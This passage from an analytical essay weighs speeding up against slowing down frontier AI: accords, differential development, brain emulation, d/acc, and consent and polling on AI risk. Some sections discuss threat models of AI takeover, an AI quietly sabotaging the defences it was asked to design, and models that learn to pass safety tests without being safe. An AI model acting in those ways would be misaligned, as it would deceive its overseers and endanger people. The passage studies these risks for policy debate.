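On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first. ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Altman promised OpenAI would match this commitment. A leading company therefore influenced a rival within days, but on the least demanding of the three steps. Mark Zuckerberg,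 Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company agreed to internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. As Gan notes, the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development.

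Gan's model suggests that such audits would help less than one might expect. If they led every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The companies would feel safer and race harder, putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. If they still spent 25% on safety but also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4%. Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory, but each company would still choose its own speed.

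Amodei went further on 30 November, with his call for a speed limit and Anthropic's six-week delay. If the lead is four to eight months, six weeks is between a sixth and a third of it. But that estimate is for countries, and the gap between the top American companies is probably smaller, so Anthropic could lose its position. The sacrifice is real, but it has little effect if rivals don't follow. Even in Gan's example, where one company nearly stops, the others cut their capability research by less than a third.

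## Hastening some technologies and delaying others

A race and a speed limit both change the pace of AI development as a whole. In 2002 Bostrom proposed a more selective approach, differential technological development, which means hastening technologies that protect people from disaster and delaying those that could cause one. Even if every technology will arrive eventually, people may be able to change the order. They then have to decide which technology should come first, as well as how fast technology in general should advance.

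Suppose that in 2026 researchers expect a new weapon in 2036 and a defence against it in 2040.

| Change | Weapon arrives | Defence arrives | Years without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2036 | 2040 | 4 |
| Everything arrives two years earlier | 2034 | 2038 | 4 |
| All research goes twice as fast | 2031 | 2033 | 2 |
| Only the defence arrives two years earlier | 2036 | 2038 | 2 |
| The defence arrives two years earlier and the weapon two years later | 2038 | 2038 | 0 |

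Doubling the speed of all research shortens the dangerous period as much as hastening the defence alone. But it also brings the weapon forward by five years, and governments wouldn't necessarily adapt twice as fast.

AI will probably change the order in which technologies arrive, even if nobody plans it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that it will speed up research most where reasoning and simulation are enough, as in mathematics and computational biology, and less where experiments are slow, as in drug development. That order could be unfortunate, because somebody might design a dangerous virus on a computer long before a vaccine finishes its trials.

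### Which part of brain emulation should come last

The economist Robin Hanson worked through a detailed example, brain emulation, which means copying a particular person's brain into a computer. It needs scans of the brain's cells and connections, models of how each kind of cell behaves, and enough computing power to run the result. If it worked, the emulation (Hanson calls it an "em") would think and work much like the original person, and anyone with the hardware could copy it.

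Hanson (1994) argued in *If Uploads Come First* that delaying brain emulations (ems) would make their arrival more sudden and its effects more unequal, because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime. If computers were already cheap enough to run ems fast and in huge numbers when the first ones arrived, billions of copies of the first few dozen people emulated might fill almost every job.

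In *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* Hanson considers the three ingredients separately. Suppose the scans and cell models are ready while the computers for one em still cost $1 billion. Only a few governments and companies could afford one. If the price of computing power halves every two and a half years, the cost falls to about $1 million in 25 years, which gives people time to adapt. If the cell models instead arrive last, after those 25 years, a company with $1 billion could run a thousand ems at once.

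These prices are invented, but they illustrate why Hanson thinks the transition is least disruptive if computing power matures last and most disruptive if cell modelling does. He would therefore hurry cell modelling most and scanning less, and he weakly favours delaying computing power. His reasoning resembles the overhang argument, except that he accepts the awkward consequence that more computing power sooner is undesirable.

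Whether haste smooths a transition depends on which ingredient is missing and what improves while people wait for it. In a footnote to the 1994 article, Hanson wrote that delaying machines that build things atom by atom would probably make their arrival less sudden, because ordinary manufacturing would have more time to catch up. Designing products for such machines in advance would make their arrival more sudden.

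Hanson also wants to hasten ems because he thinks they would have lives worth living, make civilisation richer and survive diseases that kill people. But he puts most weight on making the transition less disruptive, since civilisation would be especially vulnerable to collapse or a seizure of power during that period.

#### If a single AI could take over

Hanson's advice also depends on his view that a single AI is pretty unlikely to take over the world suddenly. He supports this view with the Great Filter, the idea that some step between lifeless matter and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely hard, because nobody has seen such a civilisation. If the hard step is still ahead, something will probably stop humanity too. But an AI that killed its makers and spread through space would be as visible as they would have been, so the lack of visible civilisations is a reason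 to fear other dangers more. An AI could also destroy its makers without spreading through space, which weakens this argument.

If we don't share Hanson's doubt about a sudden takeover, the advice depends on whether people can work out how to control a powerful AI before they build it. If they can, they need time to do so, and should delay most technologies that lead towards AI, including ems. If they can't, somebody will have to control the AI while it is running, which is easier for controllers who are numerous and fast, as ems could be.

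| | Hanson's advice | If sudden takeover is likely and people can prepare control in advance | If sudden takeover is likely and people can't prepare control in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell modelling | Hurry most | Delay | Hurry, unless it leads to brain-like AI first |
| Scanning | Hurry somewhat | Delay | Hurry |
| Computing power | Delay, weakly | Delay strongly | Unclear, since both ems and AI need it |

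Hanson's firmest recommendation, to hurry cell modelling, therefore changes the most. Delaying computing, his weakest recommendation, becomes more important if people have a chance of solving the control problem first.

In 1994 Hanson assumed that designing AI might be harder than copying a brain. AI companies have since made great progress without copying one, and nobody is close to emulating a human brain. The example is now more useful for its reasoning than as practical advice, although AI could speed up neuroscience.

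### Bostrom on hardware and emulation

Bostrom also considers faster hardware progress undesirable overall. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, he expects better hardware to bring AI sooner and to let developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they have built. It would also make takeoff faster and give small projects, which may be less careful, a better chance. One advantage of a faster takeoff is that it might leave one project in control instead of several competing ones, but he doesn't think this outweighs the disadvantages.

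Bostrom is less sure than Hanson about brain emulation. People understand human minds better than alien ones, but they wouldn't understand an em (an emulated mind) that somebody had modified. An em might inherit human values, but a copy good enough to do useful work might not preserve a person's kindness, and many people aren't very kind to begin with. Ems might bring a slower takeoff, but Bostrom finds this unclear too.

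Emulation would probably also be followed by a second transition, from ems to AI. Ems might handle it better than people, since they would be fast and numerous and the gap between them and the new AI would be smaller. But civilisation would have to survive both transitions. Suppose going straight to AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and the arrival of ems carries 5%. Developing emulation first would be safer only if ems reduced the later risk from AI to below about 16%, because 0.95 × 0.84 is about 0.8, the chance of avoiding catastrophe by going straight to AI.

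Research on emulation may also fail to produce ems. Scientists could instead use what they learn about how brain cells work to build brain-like (neuromorphic) AI. If half of all attempts at emulation led to neuromorphic AI, with a 30% risk of catastrophe, emulation would be worth pursuing only if ems reduced the later risk from AI to about 5%. These numbers are again invented, but a moderate chance of this side effect makes emulation much harder to justify.

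Bostrom thinks neuromorphic (brain-like) AI is probably bad, while Cotton-Barratt and Ord would perhaps prefer it because its opacity might slow takeoff. Suppose an AI with a clear design has a 50% chance of a fast takeoff, and the risk of catastrophe is 40% in a fast takeoff and 10% in a slow one, for an overall risk of 25%. If a neuromorphic AI is harder to control, so that these risks are 60% and 15%, it is safer only if the chance of a fast takeoff falls below about 22%.

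Recent experience makes such a large reduction doubtful. Today's language models are also very hard to understand, yet Anthropic's models already lead about a quarter of its AI research and development. This difficulty may prevent an AI from rewriting itself directly, but an AI doesn't have to understand its own network to write better training software or run experiments on its successor.

### Defensive acceleration

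Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has made the best-known recent proposal for differential development. His essay "My techno-optimism" was a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but wants to hasten defensive technologies in particular. He also wants them to work without a central authority, because the authority might be the source of the danger.

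Buterin calls this approach d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) considers how an AI might take over the world and proposes a defence against each route. More secure hardware and software would protect against hacking. Clean indoor air, early detection of viruses, and vaccines that any hospital could make would protect against an engineered plague. Tools that help people check claims would protect against manipulation.

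Buterin found one criticism of his first essay especially compelling: if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there is too little time to build all these defences, so people also have to slow down the dangerous technology. He proposed two temporary measures in response. The first is legal liability, which would extend to the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses in an attack, and so give everyone a reason to improve security.

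If that isn't enough, Buterin would give international bodies the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would need three signatures every week to keep running, and nobody could approve one chip without approving all of them, so a government couldn't exempt its own army. Such a pause would leave a large stock of idle chips, and its organisers would have to bring them back gradually to avoid a sudden jump in computing power. He regards both measures as stopgaps because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later, and the defences have to be ready by then.

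#### What defences can do in a fast takeoff

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely quickly and, in one ending, kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if AI can cure ageing and cover forests with factories by 2030, the second-best AI can install air filters to protect people from such weapons.

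Buterin estimates that cleaner air could reduce the spread of airborne disease fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold and stronger immune defences 1.5-fold, for a combined reduction of 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). Someone with measles infects about 15 others if nobody is immune, so this would bring the number below one and the outbreak would die out. But his full range is about 10 to 20, and a tenfold reduction would leave 1.5, enough for measles to keep spreading. The defences don't have to be perfect, though, since a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI from trying.

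Buterin's argument holds only if the AI does not already control local security forces, cannot hack every defence at once, and does not persuade people that they don't need defences. He concedes that defence is unrealistic if one developer gets very far ahead. He therefore opposes helping a leading company win faster, even if its intentions are good, and he thinks superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three.

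Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that longer timelines leave more room for defence but doubts that defence can work in a fast takeoff. He thinks a six-month lead would probably be too much for defenders to overcome. Defence would also require at least one company close behind the leader to have an AI that does what people want, and the extra work of making it safe might put that company more than three months behind. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, added that even hundreds of competing companies might not help, because they would train their AI systems with similar methods and data, so the systems might share faults.

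Davidson replied that six months may not matter much, because an AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. He also suggested that a company could catch an AI that deliberately designs poor defences by asking it for the fifty most promising projects, asking human experts separately, and investigating if the AI had missed an obviously good idea. Kokotajlo thought the AI could fund many impressive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it, and that employees would never agree on whether this was sabotage.

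Kokotajlo seems right that people shouldn't rely on an untrustworthy AI to build the defences against itself. Davidson's point about infrastructure also applies to the defenders, who need time to fit millions of buildings with filters. In a takeoff of a few months, people would have to depend mostly on what they had already installed. Air filters, ultraviolet lamps and many software repairs don't require more advanced AI, so people can hasten them now without bringing AGI forward. These defences would be useful in a slow takeoff, a fast one or an ordinary epidemic.

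Yudkowsky doubts that people will do this in time. In the same discussion, he asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions before chatbots began to encourage them. His example illustrates how a technically easy defence can still arrive late because nobody was paid to build it.

### Safety work that speeds up capability

Unlike air filters, work on making AI do what people intend often makes AI more powerful. The most important example is training from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers use those predictions to train the first model. Christiano helped develop this method at OpenAI as an early step towards safe AI. It also made language models much easier to use, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

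Christiano defended his work on RLHF in a January 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that RLHF contributed little to companies' income at that time, since simpler techniques worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. He also argued that researchers needed to put simple solutions into practice before they could study harder problems. Without RLHF, he thought, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then been surprised more suddenly.

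The argument about income looks weak now, because chatbots soon became a very large business. The claim that others would have developed the method is more convincing, since companies had an obvious reason to want helpful models. But it only limits how much the research could have sped up AI development, and even a few months may matter if they make a race start sooner.

A safety project that speeds up AI can still be worthwhile. At the rates in the earlier example of a pause after AGI, each month of safety work removes about 0.4% of the remaining risk before AGI arrives and about 5.6% during the first year afterwards. A project that brings AGI forward by a month therefore has to reduce the risk by more than 0.4% to make up for the lost month, while one that loses a month of that first year has to reduce it by more than 5.6%. In a fast takeoff, safety researchers have more reason to avoid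 speeding up AI, or at least to keep their results private.

Having AI do the safety research may not solve the problem, though some people hope it will. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that AI may speed up capability research more than safety research, because safety is harder to measure. An AI can try thousands of changes to a model and keep the ones that raise its score on a programming test. Safety researchers often have no comparable score, and a model may do well on a safety test without being safe, because it has learned to pass the test. If AI does speed up capability research more, hastening automated research in general would make new capabilities more likely to arrive before the safety methods they need.

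#### Who should give up computing power

Companies could counteract this by giving safety research more computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether that power should come from customers or from capability research. Either choice hastens safety research, but only taking it from capability research also delays AI. That delay gives safety researchers more time but prolongs the danger from existing models.

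The model uses the same judgements as Gan's earlier papers, including an 18-month takeoff and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during takeoff, or about two months' worth.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Longest delay to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed, with 5% of computing power for safety | 75% | None |
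| 14.8% for safety throughout, taken from customers | 58% | None |
| More for safety early on, taken from customers | 51% | None |
| More for safety early on, taken from customers and capability research | 50% | Half a month |

Timing matters more here than who pays. The policy in the third row starts with more than a third of computing power on safety and returns to 5% halfway through the rise in capability. As in Gan's earlier model, safety research is worth most at the start, and customers also lose less then because the models are weaker and computing power is scarcer. (The last row assumes that customers couldn't use the chips that capability research no longer needed after takeoff. If they could, cutting research would gain almost nothing at this budget.)

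If the safety budget is larger, capability research should give up computing power too, because customers who have already lost most of theirs would badly miss the rest. It should also do so if it uses so much of a company's computing power that a small cut barely slows it, which happens above 64% in Gan's model. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. This figure includes free users and some safety work, so it isn't conclusive, but it suggests that Anthropic should take the computing power for extra safety research from capability research.

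Gan then tests 13 assumptions about how safety research works. In ten of them, safety research doesn't advance capability, and a regulator who has to fix the shares in advance does almost as well as one who knows which assumption is true and has the same limit on lost services. The chance of catastrophe differs by at most 0.15 percentage points. If safety research also advances capability, the difference can reach 5.9 points. The safety research then makes up for some of the lost capability research, so a regulator who knew this could have required more safety work without customers losing more services.

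Treating the side effect as a saving makes sense for the single, obedient company in Gan's model. But a real company in a race would have reason to choose the safety projects that helped its products most, or to label ordinary research as safety. Outsiders would find this hard to detect. Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety relies on best-effort labels for a single week. An auditor would need much better records, and would still have to decide how to count a method like training from human feedback.

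## Who may impose the risk, and for whose benefit

Defenders of haste often treat two different aims as one: reducing harm and getting benefits sooner. Some think an earlier AI would be less dangerous, while others think it would bring cures and wealth sooner, and that these are worth some extra danger. A company similarly confuses these aims when it labels ordinary product research as safety work, because it claims to be reducing harm when it may mostly want a better product sooner.

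The two reasons can lead to opposite choices. In the earlier example of a pause after AGI, hurrying raised the risk at launch from 12% to 13% but gave the average person a better chance of living to see a safe launch. Someone who hastens AI to reduce harm should reject that plan, while someone who wants benefits for people alive today should accept it. Anyone who justifies haste by those benefits also has to say who gets them and who agreed to the danger.

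### Launching now or never

Bostrom's 97% threshold for launching now comes from a short calculation. It compares the 40 years that the average person has left to live with the 1,400 that he assumes after a successful launch. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching now gives people more expected years than never launching if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

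He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation. The operation might kill the patient, but the disease will if it is left untreated.

The threshold depends on how long and how well people would live after a success. If they had 60 years to live instead of 1,400, the threshold would fall to 33%, or to 67% if those years were also twice as good. The calculation also assumes that everybody gets the treatment. If only a tenth of people did, average life expectancy after a safe launch would be 176 years and the threshold would be 77%, but the other nine-tenths would have risked their lives without benefiting.

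Bostrom doesn't offer this as policy advice, partly because nobody can simply choose when superintelligence arrives, and attempts to change the date have side effects. The calculation also leaves out future generations. Its "now or never" choice omits the option of waiting, which is often better in his own timing models at risks far below 97%.

These qualifications didn't satisfy Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a reckless conclusion and, if anyone objects, answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström also doubts that the calculation reflects what people want. If you asked an average person what risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he expects they would find the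 question crazy. He thinks it would be paternalistic to insist that they are confused about their own wishes.

Bostrom answered similar objections from readers in an online discussion of the paper. He said he wouldn't, all things considered, endorse the view that only existing people matter, but that it might be one part of a more plausible mixture of views. He conceded that people might well quote the paper without its qualifications. He also said the 97% figure shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable.

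One reader proposed a different deal, in which 97% of people die for certain and the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is 42 years, the same as in a gamble with a 97% risk of killing everyone. Almost everybody would find the deal monstrous. Bostrom replied that killing people at random may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that the deal would leave people much more unequal. Both points are reasonable, but if two choices with the same life expectancy can differ so much morally, life expectancy can't determine whether anyone may launch.

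### Present people and future generations

Bostrom is better known for his argument in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that, if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction.

If civilisation could last another billion years, a delay of ten million years would use up 1% of that future, roughly what people would gain by cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point. For people alive today, the same reduction is worth far less delay. It would prevent 80 million expected deaths, and about 62 million people die each year. The reduction is therefore worth about 15 months of delay, if superintelligence would have prevented all the deaths in that time.

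The ten-million-year figure also holds only if waiting is safe. If the background risk of extinction were 0.1% a year, waiting ten years would cancel the gain. Concern for future generations therefore supports a long delay only if civilisation can survive it.

Many people presumably care about humanity's future without giving unborn generations as much weight as they give the living. The table assumes that a person values humanity's survival as much as a certain number of extra years of their own life, and that humanity would survive without superintelligence.

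| Value of humanity's survival, in years of one's own life | Highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,400 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 12% |

A mild concern for the future hardly changes the result, but a strong one changes it completely. In the online discussion, Bostrom pointed out that governments spend much less on future generations than on present citizens, and often leave large debts. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out. The critic seems right, although we can't infer from public budgets which row of the table describes most people.

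Häggström sympathizes with the argument about future generations but now considers it an impractical detour, because people already have enough reason to object if AI might kill everyone by 2030.

### Whether a good bet needs consent

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a rising drawbridge and offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström notes that this driver at least asked, while Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

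Better odds don't remove the need to ask people's permission, even if superintelligence offers much more than five minutes. A surgeon who operates on a sleeping stranger because the odds are good wrongs the stranger, even if the operation cures him. Bostrom accepted in the online discussion that the patient in his comparison presumably makes the final decision. He said that an analysis of the risks can help whoever decides, but doesn't determine who that should be.

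Consent is much harder to define for eight billion people. If everyone had to agree, any one person could block a technology, and few important technologies would have been allowed. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his later essay, he suggests that developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

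Defenders of haste can answer that delay also kills people who never agreed to it. The 170,000 people who die each day have no say in whether researchers take another year. This is a serious point because it means delay needs a justification too.

It also shows why no launch date would suit everybody. Suppose launching today carries a 20% risk. Someone with a 10% chance of dying in the next year should wait a year only if the risk will fall below about 11%. A healthy 20-year-old, whose chance of dying is about 0.07%, should wait even if the risk will fall only to 19.9%. Bostrom concludes that old, sick or poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch, and that giving their interests extra weight brings the best date forward. He adds that their wishes may differ, since a grandmother may care more about her grandchildren's safety than about her own chance of a cure.

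However, this conflict is a reason to decide publicly, and it doesn't entitle a company to decide alone. A person who believes that delay is killing millions can try to persuade voters. There may also be ways to save some of those lives without risking everyone else's, such as using existing AI for medical research. If people wait and later regret it, they can still launch the AI, although that would be too late for those who died in the meantime.

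Consent would also have to cover the total risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against allowing each new model a separate 2%, because the risks would add up. He thinks developers should have to show convincingly before each release that the risk is small.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls give some idea of whether people would agree to the risk, though they can't replace an election. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) describes a survey of 1,509 American adults, who were told that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on AI systems that "can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place" and asked whether they supported the idea. Of these, 67% were in favour, 16% were opposed and 17% weren't sure.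 The question attributed the proposal to experts and mentioned no drawbacks, which probably made the pause easier to support.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64% of Americans wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe, and only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible". The institute campaigns for such a pause and published the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban until there was scientific agreement on safety and "strong public buy-in". Roussel and colleagues cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll to corroborate the 64%, but that poll dates from 2023 and was on a different question, whether AI threatened humanity's future (61% thought it did).

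The answers also depend on the alternatives offered. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute had 1,007 likely American voters choose between pairs of policies. The table gives results from the institute's *The AI Safety Majority*.

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% |

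A campaigner could truthfully report either that most voters prefer a ban or that most reject one. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) concludes that most voters want safe deployment rather than a ban or a free-for-all, which is consistent with all three results.

Speed on its own is also unpopular. In May 2026, 71% of Americans said in an Economist/YouGov poll that AI development was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

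These results make it hard for a company to claim that the public has agreed to speeding up AI development. But they don't show what people would choose after hearing Bostrom's argument about deaths from delay, and Americans are only about 4% of the people at risk. The Future of Life Institute (2025) also found that few Americans expect expert-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI. If takeoff were fast, people who had agreed to expert-level AI would have done so without realising that superhuman AI would soon follow.

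### The unilateralist's curse

Without a collective decision, each developer decides for itself whether haste is safe. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) explains why this leads to too much risk even if every developer wants only the common good. If any member of a group can act alone, someone will act whenever the most optimistic member thinks the group should.

Suppose haste is dangerous, and each of ten developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead.

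| Number of developers | Chance that at least one wrongly judges haste safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the curse to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, if the true risk is 20% and ten developers' estimates are spread around it with a standard deviation of ten points, the lowest estimate will average about 5%. A developer who finds that all its competitors consider haste too dangerous should therefore suspect its own estimate.

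The unilateralist's curse is worse for haste than for delay, because one developer can speed up the whole field by releasing a powerful model but can't stop the others by slowing down.

The published version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), proposes a principle that discourages acting alone in such cases. Its effect depends on how many developers must agree. If two of the ten have to judge haste safe, the chance of a mistake falls from 65% to 26%, and if six do, it falls to about 1 in 7,000. Requiring all ten to agree would be too strict, because if haste were safe and each developer had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise, they would go ahead only 35% of the time.

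A vote among the ten developers is much more useful if their errors are independent. If all ten relied on the same flawed safety test, they would tend to be wrong together, and a vote would add little. The group would need to include people who use other evidence.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't clearly support the principle of conformity, as Bostrom and his co-authors concede. Many people who defied the consensus turned out to be right, and a society that always stopped them would learn very little. This is a good objection to conformity in general, but it is weaker for extinction risks, because history can't include a case in which someone took such a risk and humanity died out.

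### Self-serving belief

The developers in the worked example are honest and unbiased, but real developers have reasons to want haste to be safe. Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as motives for hastening AI that are unrelated to anyone else's life expectancy. If such motives raised each developer's chance of misjudging the danger from 10% to 20%, the chance that at least one of the ten went ahead would rise from 65% to 89%.

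Häggström suspects Amodei of this kind of motivated reasoning, and thinks glory and ambition probably influence him more than money does. He adds that intelligence doesn't reliably protect people from such reasoning. Amodei's later calls for a slower pace count somewhat against Häggström's suspicion. But outsiders can't measure Amodei's sincerity, and even if he is sincere, he may be deceiving himself.

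People who want to go ahead may also treat a qualified reassurance as permission. The physicists who checked whether the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere thought it very unlikely, but in their 1946 report they still called further work "highly desirable". Häggström finds similar language in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, where OpenAI judged that the model probably couldn't copy itself and gather resources on its own, but asked for more research. In both cases the work went ahead and the feared disaster didn't happen, but that doesn't show that the evidence was good enough beforehand.

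Advocates of a pause can deceive themselves too, so people with less to gain should check the estimates on both sides.

### Promises to make in advance

Anyone hastening AI in good faith could make that easier by first writing down what they hope to achieve by it and what would count as failure. What they promise should match their reason for hastening.

| Reason for haste | A promise outsiders could check | A sign that it has failed |
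|---|---|---|
| Using up an overhang | Don't add to the world's supply of AI chips | The company finances new chip factories |
| More time to study powerful systems | Keep each new system out of general use for a stated number of months | The company releases one early to match a rival |
| Influence from being ahead | Spend a stated part of the lead on safety once an outside body says the danger has begun | The company spends the lead on its next model |
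| Earlier cures for people alive today | Make the cures available to everyone, and accept a public limit on the total risk | Only rich customers get them, or the company sets its own limit |

Somebody outside the company also needs to judge and enforce the promises, since Anthropic weakened its own promise to pause when its rivals kept going. A company could, for example, deposit a large sum with an independent trustee and lose it if the trustee found the company had broken its promise. It would also have to say in advance which test results would stop a launch, because a company is more likely to choose a strict standard before it has a product ready to release.
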